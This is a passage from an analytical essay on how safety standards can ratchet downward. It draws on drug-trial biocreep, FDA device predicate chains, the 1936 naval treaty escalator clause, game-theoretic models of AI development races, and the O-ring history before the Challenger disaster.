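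They first assumed that a drug works equally well in every trial, and under that assumption biocreep was rare. The worst results came when the average new drug was much weaker than the original, with a ratio of 1.17 instead of 1.5. An ineffective drug was then approved in only 6% of sequences, and a harmful one in 1%. Those figures fell to 1% and 0.1% when each trial had 500 events instead of 100. In the set of sequences they describe in most detail, the standard tended to rise and fall instead of sinking steadily, because some new drugs were better.

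The results got much worse when a drug's effect could change from one trial to the next. For example, an old drug might add 30 percentage points to the cure rate of patients who can respond to it and nothing to the rate of those who can't. A new drug with no effect would do 30 points worse than the old one in a trial where every patient can respond, but only 15 points worse in a trial where half can. In the second trial, an analyst who assumes the old drug still adds 30 points would conclude that the new drug keeps half the benefit.

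Everson-Stewart and Emerson modeled this by reducing the share of responsive patients from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who were doing well stopped volunteering. An ineffective drug was now approved in up to 16.3% of sequences. Larger trials helped less than before, and with 500 events the figure still reached 10.2%.

They then let the quality of new drugs depend on the current standard, which is closest to what a competitor-relative clause allows. When new drugs were usually a little weaker than the original but did not get worse over time, no ineffective drug was approved in any of the 1,000 sequences. When new drugs were instead usually a little weaker than the current standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 23.3% of sequences, or 44% if the analysts also ignored the uncertainty about the standard's own effect. All three results assume a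 falling share of responsive patients, so they do not show the effect of depending on the standard alone. But when new drugs varied widely in quality, following the standard reduced biocreep, probably because an outstanding drug could raise the quality of later ones.

In the simulated sequences that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined for causes, the first ineffective drug appeared no earlier than the fifth trial and typically around the ninth, so a short record without failures is weak evidence that a chain is safe. Those sequences also tended to begin with a trial that had exaggerated the original drug's benefit, which made every later comparison easier to pass. Deliberately choosing the easiest drug to compare against made almost no difference, because the drugs that looked easiest to match in one respect were harder to match in another.

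Evidence from real trials is less reassuring. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent an average loss of effect. It also cites earlier findings that researchers sometimes set wide margins, perhaps to avoid the cost of very large trials.

Drug trials clearly meet two of the four conditions for a ratchet. One company's approved drug changes the comparison for the next company, and the step repeats. The other two conditions are weaker, because a better drug can raise the standard about as easily as a worse one lowers it, and regulators may set a floor by demanding a minimum benefit over a placebo. In the simulations, good new drugs and the burden of proof mostly kept the standard up. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, proposes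 tying the margin partly to the original placebo trials, which amounts to a fixed baseline.

The simulations could treat drug quality as partly a matter of luck because a drug company cannot decide exactly how effective its drug will be. This is an important difference from AI, where a developer decides how strict to make its filters. If the developer's framework lets it go 5 above the worst rival, it can aim for exactly 5.

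### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In the United States, many medical devices reach patients without a clinical trial. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can instead show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have qualified by equivalence to an earlier device, and so on back to devices sold before Congress began regulating them in 1976.

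In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) followed one of these chains back to its beginning. It led to the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Using the agency's database and documents from its freedom of information office, the researchers traced the implant's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the cup side of the joint and 15 of the ball and its sleeve.

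The new hip's clearance traced back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes Ardaugh and colleagues explaining that surgeons had abandoned all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

This was legal because a device that its manufacturer had withdrawn still counted as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the law obliged the agency to accept such predicates. So when a company quietly and voluntarily recalled a dangerous product, others could still cite it.

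The chain had another weakness. The ASR XL resembled earlier hips in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its ball size (though its ball was larger), but no earlier hip had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Something similar could happen with AI models. A developer might argue that its model is no more capable than one rival's and that its safeguards are no weaker than another's, when the first rival has strong safeguards and the second has a weak model. Both comparisons would be true, even though nobody had yet sold a model that was both as capable and as poorly protected.

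By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales, which follows patients after surgery, reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

The figure of 95 counts all the devices in a branching family tree, where one device may have several predicates, so it doesn't mean 95 steps in a row. Ardaugh and colleagues also didn't measure how much worse each device was than its predicates. The oldest ancestors were already bad, so this was probably not a slow decline from a good original. The tree does show that clearance can pass down through decades of comparisons without anybody checking whether the devices are safe.

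### Sixty-one meshes from two ancestors

In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) worked in the other direction, starting with two old products and looking for every later device whose clearance relied on them. Surgeons had used these synthetic meshes to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. The researchers searched FDA records by application number and found 61 such devices, though they noted that they had probably missed some.

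One of the two ancestors was the Mersilene mesh of 1954, which surgeons had used to repair hernias. The other, the ProteGen sling of 1996, had qualified by equivalence to Mersilene, although *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. The same review notes that FDA guidance from 1999 called for tests of how much force a mesh could take before it tore or burst, but not of how it held up under repeated strain. A new mesh could therefore match the old one in every required test and still be unsuitable for its new place in the body. As in the simulated trials, where a drug's effect changed with the patients, a finding from one setting did not hold in another.

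ProteGen's manufacturer took it off the market after complications increased, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*, but later meshes continued to rely on its clearance. Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in any of the 61 applications. For the products later tested in randomized trials, the first results came out a median of 5 years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

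By then the products had often changed. The FDA based its second safety warning, published in 2011, on studies from 1996 onward. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* notes that most of the meshes in those studies were no longer on sale. AI models are replaced even faster, so a careful study of one may appear after its successor has become the new point of comparison.

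A product cleared through this chain was not necessarily bad. Heneghan and colleagues cite evidence that mid-urethral slings, a related treatment for incontinence, are safe and effective, and one of the products whose clearance traced back to ProteGen was a tape of that type. But the procedure provided no way to distinguish the good products from the bad ones.

All four conditions held for these devices, with some qualifications. One company's clearance changed what the next company had to show. Lowering the requirement was much easier than raising it. A manufacturer could apply 90 days before it planned to start selling. By contrast, Congress told the FDA in 1990 to decide how it would move the riskiest devices to full review, and 19 types were still waiting at the end of 2012. There was a partial floor. Meshes had to pass laboratory tests of strength and compatibility with the body, but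 there was no minimum standard for how patients fared. Every cleared device could serve as a predicate for another.

Outside measurement stopped both chains. Registries compared the ASR XL with all other hips instead of with its predicates, and its failure rate stood out. In May 2011 the FDA then ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2012 the FDA issued 119 similar orders for meshes. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it had changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 manufacturers were running only seven studies in response, and none had reported results. In January 2016 the FDA moved the prolapse meshes into its highest risk class, which requires a fuller review before sale. Even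 that review does not guarantee a randomized trial, as Redberg said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

AI lacks an equivalent of the joint registry for the dangers that matter most. Hip operations are common and failures are easy to count, so a failure rate of 13% stands out against a normal rate of about 3%, but nobody can wait for biological attacks to accumulate before judging whether safeguards work. AI also lacks the public record that exists for hip devices. FDA applicants have to name their predicates, which is how *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* could later trace the lineages of 2,118 devices. An AI developer that judges its safeguards sufficient partly because of a rival's model may never publish which model that was.

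The FDA's rule was looser than most of the AI clauses in one respect, because it let a manufacturer rely on a device that had left the market years before. Most of the clauses refer to models that rivals are currently developing or selling. This difference matters less for clauses that never require a developer to restore its safeguards.

### The naval escalator clause

Governments have also written an exception that depends on what a rival does into a binding agreement, and then used it. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), also known as the Second London Naval Treaty. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships from a 1922 treaty and lowered the limit on their guns' caliber from 16 inches to 14. Japan had signed the 1922 treaty but not the new one, and the three signatories expected it to build what it liked.

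The treaty dealt with this in two places. Article 4 raised the gun limit to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty ordered, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each member could exceed them as far as it thought its national security required. It first had to tell the other members exactly what it planned and why, consult them on keeping the excess to a minimum, and wait three months.

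Both provisions came into use within about two years:

| Date | Largest gun | Largest battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty as signed, March 1936 | 14 inches | 35,000 tons |
| After Japan's refusal, April 1937 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| After the protocol of June 1938 | 16 inches | 45,000 tons |

Matthew Wright (2018), in a history for Navy General Board, corrects the common belief that the gun clause also raised the weight limit automatically. The weight limit rose only after a negotiation. Japan could change the gun limit just by withholding its agreement, much as Google DeepMind's protocols once depended on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

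The gun clause did not help Britain, which had pressed for the lower limit of 14 inches mainly to save money. Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered, so it built all five ships of the King George V class with 14-inch guns. The United States, on a slightly different schedule, switched its new ships to 16-inch guns.

The negotiations over weight began on March 31, 1938, and rested on guesses about Japan's ships. Japanese diplomats had hinted at 40,000 tons, and the British and Americans suspected at least 43,000. According to Wright, the Americans wanted a limit of 45,000 tons or more, partly because they wanted faster ships. The British wanted about 40,000, because their docks could not take much wider ships. On June 30 the three countries settled on 45,000. According to Hansard (1938), the official record of debates, the minister for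 the navy, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than the government had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached". He added that Britain did not currently intend to build ships over 40,000 tons and hoped that other European navies would do the same.

Suspicion about one country's ships raised the limit for every member of the treaty, and the least restrictive member largely set the new number. The higher limit also spread to other countries. Britain signed a similar agreement with Germany the same day, the Soviet Union followed in July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938), and Italy joined in December (British treaty record, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). None of these countries had to show that Japan's ships threatened it in particular.

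Two of the four conditions clearly held. An outsider's conduct changed the members' own limits, and loosening them was easier than tightening them again. Under Article 25, a member could keep its exemption until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, even if the outsider scrapped its ship. The treaty provided for talks in late 1940 on whether to reduce the limits, but by then Europe was at war.

The gun clause limited how far the rules could loosen. It allowed guns of up to 16 inches, which only restored the limit of 1922. Article 25 named no maximum, so the members had to negotiate one.

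Members could not use Article 25 to keep exceeding the limits in response to one another, because only a ship built by a country outside the treaty could trigger it. When the United States built its Iowa class to the new limit of 45,000 tons, those ships gave Britain no right to build 50,000-ton ones. A neighboring article also stated that construction by members within the limits did not count as a change of circumstances.

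The members could have used Article 25 again to exceed the 45,000-ton limit had they known in 1938 or 1939 that Japan's new Yamato-class battleships would displace well over 60,000 tons. The limit stayed at 45,000 tons partly because Japan kept the ships' size secret. Then the outbreak of war in September 1939 gave the members at war a separate right to suspend it.

Navies had a stronger reason to match a rival than AI developers do. Battleships were built to fight other battleships, so a larger Japanese ship made a 35,000-ton British one less effective. A rival's poorly protected AI model gives attackers an alternative, but it does not make another developer's filters less effective. Battleships also took years to build, which left time for three months of notice and consultation, whereas an AI developer can change its filters in an afternoon.

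## Testing whether competition pushes the bar down

A clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival does matters only if the developer would gain by using it. Game theory studies such situations, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. A player's *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. Competition can ratchet safeguards down only if developers' best response to a rival's weaker safeguards is to weaken their own. If their best response is to change nothing, one company's lapse affects only that company's models.

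### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

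A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. It has two options:

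- It can undercut the leader and win. Its AI then succeeds with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so this is worth almost *s* − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. As long as the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the follower undercuts it, and the leader then reduces its own safety just enough to get back in front. This stops when the leader reaches *s* = Δ/*e*, because the follower no longer gains by taking more risk. If the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*, the leader can keep every precaution and still win.

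With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.5, the chances for the same two leads are 80% and 20%. Disaster is therefore most likely when the race is close and the teams hate to lose to each other.

Until the cuts stop, each team has to match the other's safety cuts in full. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and the follower cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.5, the leader has to cut its own from just under 0.7 to just under 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect (or race to the bottom)", but it lacks one of the four conditions for a ratchet, because raising safety is no harder than lowering it. If the leader pulled further ahead, or the teams became friendlier, the leader would take more precautions again.

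### More teams, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average chance of disaster when luck determines each team's capability. The table uses these formulas with capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
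| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all three cases, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

More surprisingly, knowing how capable rivals are can give a team more reason to cut safety. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut would change the result, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell, and the cut probably wouldn't. This seems to count against the close study of rivals that competitor-relative clauses call for, although the teams in this race choose once and simultaneously, and can't reach an agreement or respond to anyone who breaks it.

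### How far one cut can spread

A real developer might follow a rival only part of the way. Its response slope, *b*, is the number of points by which it lowers its safeguards for each point its rival lowers them. Suppose Alder and Birch, two of the invented developers from earlier, have safeguards that an expert scores out of 100, and both have a slope of 0.5. Alder cuts its safeguards by 10 points for reasons unrelated to Birch, such as a new manager wanting faster releases. Birch responds with a cut of 5, Alder with a further 2.5, Birch with 1.25, and so on. In total, Alder's score falls by about 13.3 points and Birch's by about 6.7.

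In general, let Alder's own reason for cutting be worth *d* points, and let *x* and *y* be the total falls at Alder and Birch. Alder's total is its own cut plus its response to Birch, so *x* = *d* + *by*. Birch only responds, so *y* = *bx*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = *d* + *b*²*x*, and therefore:

*x* = *d*/(1 − *b*²) and *y* = *bd*/(1 − *b*²)

With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same cut of 10 leads to total cuts of 52.6 points by Alder and 47.4 by Birch. The fall is steep but levels off, because each response is 10% smaller than the cut before it. At a slope of 1, the responses never shrink, and the fall continues until there are no safeguards left to cut or the developers reach some other floor.

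The limit is lower if a developer responds separately to each of several rivals, because the responses add up. With three developers, a slope of 0.5 toward each of the other two is enough to make the bar fall endlessly. If a developer responds only to the average of its rivals, the number of rivals doesn't change the limit.

A framework can also allow a steeper response than a developer would choose on commercial grounds. In the earlier example, Birch could always go 5 above the worst rival's count, which is a slope of 1 with an extra 5 at each step, so there was no level of danger at which the process had to stop. But the clause only set a maximum. If Birch had little to gain from weaker filters, it would have used only part of the allowance, or none.

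The arithmetic so far describes competitive pressure but not a ratchet. If Alder's manager leaves and the company restores the 10 points, each developer improves in response to the other until both return to where they began. In a ratchet, developers follow their rivals' cuts but ignore their improvements. With a slope of 0.5, Birch then stays 6.7 points down after Alder restores its 10. Alder stays 3.3 points down because that part of its fall was a response to Birch.

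Birch's response to Alder's next cut depends on its baseline. If Birch compares Alder's safeguards with their original level, a second cut of 10 gives it no reason to move, because its own safeguards are already as low as that cut would justify. If Birch instead measures each new cut from the current situation, its safeguards fall another 6.7 points each time, or 67 points over ten cuts. A slope below 1 therefore limits the damage from one cut, but not from a series of cuts if the baseline moves.

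### Racing past a safe limit

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. Each company continuously chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions determine how capable AI can be without danger, and this safe limit rises at a steady speed *g*, which is below full speed. Once the more advanced company passes the limit, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. The danger may grow as that company moves further past the limit. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's AI improves.

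The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race from the safe limit. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not. A company that races alone from the limit earns at least as much as if both raced, and that is more than restraint offers.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
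- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which puts the companies in the middle case. Both would do better if they stayed at the limit together. But if the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing too. A leader that expects its rival to race will therefore race as well, for a gain of about 1.5%. With these same incentives, the two companies could stay at the limit permanently or keep racing past it, depending on what each expects the other to do.

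A crossing can also become too large to reverse. When both companies are past the limit by the same small distance, restraint means pausing until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance, they race on even if neither has changed its rules, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh's analysis also provides a better argument for competitor-relative clauses than the ones the companies give. In the middle case, both companies can sustain restraint if each holds back as long as the other does and races forever after any departure. This resembles a clause that provides no way to restore the limit once it is dropped, and it protects the limit because each company knows that crossing it would end an arrangement that benefits them both. The threat works only if it hurts the company that crosses first. If OpenAI relaxed its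 misuse filters because a rival had none, the rival might hardly be hurt. The companies also have to observe each other accurately, since a false alarm could start a permanent race, but they struggle to judge each other's models and safeguards.

Fudenberg and Koh show why observation matters by considering companies that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. A company that secretly races for a period *L* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. If the rival takes six months to find out and *g* is 0.5, the lead is three months of work at full speed. For a range of hazards, restraint survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who track a company's internal models, and give METR as an example.

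Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close can then only be tempted to cut its precautions, whereas companies that compete repeatedly can use the same knowledge to enforce restraint. AI developers release models several times a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of repeated competition seems closer to their situation. Both results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, though, so we can infer little from them about the effects of knowing rivals' safeguards.

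Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's game choose only their speed. They cannot move the safe limit or weaken a safeguard, so the game shows why companies might cross a limit together but not why they would change it. The game also assumes that only the most advanced company creates danger, so a second company that catches up adds none. This takes for granted the claim that the danger is "already out there" and leaves out the accidents that each additional AI system can cause.

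### Whether rivals follow one company's restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company must divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

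When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that companies do so "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many.

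According to UChicago Harris, the three researchers also find that if one company can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. Companies would then have an incentive to match each other's restraint, just as they now have one to match each other's safety cuts.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker and less certain response. In the paper, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and whoever is ahead has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

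Gan's numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not a forecast. He took an 18-month period and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of competition so that each of the three companies would spend half its computing power on capability research. If a common rule set the share that was best for all three together, each would spend only 0.06%, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

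The table shows what happens if only one company holds back.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three were bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that goes from 50% to 10% gives up 40 points, and its rivals give up 4, a slope of 0.1. In the most extreme case, the slope is 0.3. If developers responded to cuts in safeguards with that slope, an initial cut of 10 points would grow to only about 11, and the rival's safeguards would fall by about 3 points. But Gan calculated these responses for companies that slow down, and a company could respond quite differently to a rival that drops its safeguards.

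When one company holds back, it is uncertain even whether its rivals will slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a little extra speed may also gain them more. For small changes among *N* equal companies, Gan shows that rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company keeps without winning, speed up if it is less, and don't change speed if it is equal. This threshold is 3 times for three companies and 8 times for four. Gan assumed exactly 3 times for his three companies, so a small act of restraint by one has no effect on the others.

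In Gan's model, companies can't cut their safety work, which he fixes at 5% of computing power. He also calculates what happens if they must all raise it to 25%. They then increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which uses all their remaining computing power. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% if they also coordinated their speed. A minimum requirement for safeguards therefore helps, but companies still compete on whatever it doesn't restrict. An auditor who checked only the safeguards would find an improvement and could miss that the companies were developing capabilities faster.

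### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment to see what people actually do in an AI race, since theory can only show what companies would do if they calculated correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired volunteers online and had each play the head of a technology company. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

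In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

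Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recorded two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

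Fernández Domingos and Han found the results that matter for a ratchet in analyses they had not planned. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the simplest analysis that included the opponent's last choice, the odds were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. More detailed versions reduced the 70% to about 65% for a player who had just chosen Safe. In the planned mixed-effects analysis, which allowed for general differences between pairs, the figure was only 57%, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. As slopes, these increases range from 0.07 to 0.2. Both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened before, so the researchers warn against treating the association as causal.

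The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. After choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler analyses that assumed race position had the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

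Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who follow simple strategies and tend to copy the successful ones. One strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Two players who do this keep choosing Safe. Two players who start with Unsafe and then copy each other keep choosing Unsafe, and in a mixed pair, the players swap moves every round. Copying alone therefore preserves the first moves without making them worse. When success strongly influenced which strategies spread, the winning strategy depended on the maximum risk. Always choosing Unsafe did best when that risk was 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying did best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying did best at 90%.

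The volunteers risked a few pounds of their own winnings and could not harm anyone outside the game. A developer's managers have far more to gain from winning, and much of the harm from weak safeguards would fall on other people. The experiment shows that people can respond to a rival's risk-taking even when nothing forces them to, but we can't infer from it how strongly a company would respond.

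### When rivals pull standards up

Researchers have also studied decades of real decisions by competing governments. If one American state relaxes its enforcement of pollution laws to attract factories, its neighbors may feel pressure to do the same. The political scientist David Konisky tested this in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using state enforcement of three federal pollution programs between 1985 and 2000. He found that states did respond to the states they competed with for investment. But they responded even when their competitors were stricter, whereas in a race to the bottom they should respond mainly when their competitors are laxer.

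The slope was positive in both directions, so the states influenced one another without a ratchet. This may be because they were enforcing federal laws, and the federal government could step in if a state did too little. AI developers mostly have no outside authority holding them to a minimum standard in this way.

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, another political scientist, described how competition can even favor the strictest rule. He called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. Other states and the federal government later adopted stricter limits.

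The effect depends on a large market that can refuse products below its standard. It works less well for rules about how a company makes its products, because the company can move production elsewhere and still sell to the same customers. Some AI developers claim a similar "race to the top", and part of AI safety fits the pattern. If large customers or the European Union insisted on strong misuse filters, a developer might find it cheaper to use the same filters everywhere. Precautions during training and internal use are harder for customers to see, so the market is less likely to reward them.

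### A rival's crossing as an excuse

All these models treat lower safety as a way to get something, usually speed. Their players have no published rules to break and don't have to explain themselves to anyone. A real developer answers to staff, directors, customers and officials, and a rival's crossing of a danger threshold can change what the developer can tell them.

Suppose Birch would save $3 million a year by dropping a slow safety check. It expects the extra accidents to cost it $1 million and the criticism to cost it $4 million, so it keeps the check. Then Alder drops its own. No customers leave Birch for Alder, and Birch would still save $3 million by dropping the check. But Birch can now say that it is only doing what Alder does, so it expects the criticism to cost only $1 million. Dropping the check would now cost $2 million in total and save $3 million, so Birch drops it, and Cedar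 can then point to both companies if it wants to do the same.

Competition plays no part in this, since Birch gains no more from the cut than before. The low slopes in Gan's scenario and in the experiment are therefore only partly reassuring. They describe how players respond when a rival's choice affects their chance of winning, but a developer may respond to an excuse even when it is far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader with a large enough lead keeps every precaution whatever the follower does, but under a competitor-relative clause the same leader could still cite the follower's conduct as a reason to cut precautions.

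The response to an excuse can also be sudden. Birch keeps its whole check until the expected cost of criticism falls below $2 million, then removes it entirely. A researcher who had measured Birch's responses only up to that point would have found no effect.

Alder's cut may also give Birch an excuse that lasts after Alder restores its check. Birch should again face $4 million in criticism, but only if outsiders notice the change and still think the check is normal. But a rival's crossing can also make a cut harder to defend. If Alder's lapse led to a public disaster, Birch might expect more criticism than before and keep its check.

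Researchers could test this with a small change to Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Players would promise in advance to choose Safe, and would have to explain any Unsafe choice to an audience that could fine them. Only some audiences would know that the opponent had already chosen Unsafe. If these audiences fined players less, and players who knew this broke their promises more often, the excuse that the opponent chose Unsafe first would have an effect separate from the wish to win.

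## Looking for drift that nobody decided on

A developer that drops a safety check because a rival has dropped it has made a decision, which usually leaves traces. But a bar can also fall without anyone meaning to lower it. Staff may apply a standard a little more loosely each time because nothing went wrong the last time, until the organization treats breaches of its own safety norm as normal. Sociologists call this *normalization of deviance*. Or the people who remember the old standard may leave, and their successors may take the current one for the original, which ecologists call a *shifting baseline*. In either case, the written capability threshold can stay unchanged.

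### How NASA came to accept burned seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked. Each booster consisted of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint, the second as a backup for the first. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected gas to touch the rings at all, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), so any burn on a ring was a departure from the design.

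NASA had warnings before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test the joints opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and in 1980 NASA declared the joint adequate. The flights then produced this record:

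| Flight | Damage to the rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A burn 0.053 inches deep in a joint between segments | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Burns in a segment joint (up to 0.050 inches) and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that more burns might follow |
| January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two segment joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
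| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed, and the backup burned 0.032 inches deep | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 to January 1986 | Burns or leaks on three more flights | Staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch |

In 1981 the standard was still that no gas should reach the rings. By 1984 engineers had calculated that a burn could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held in a laboratory test. Burns of up to 0.090 inches became acceptable, with a margin of about 5%.

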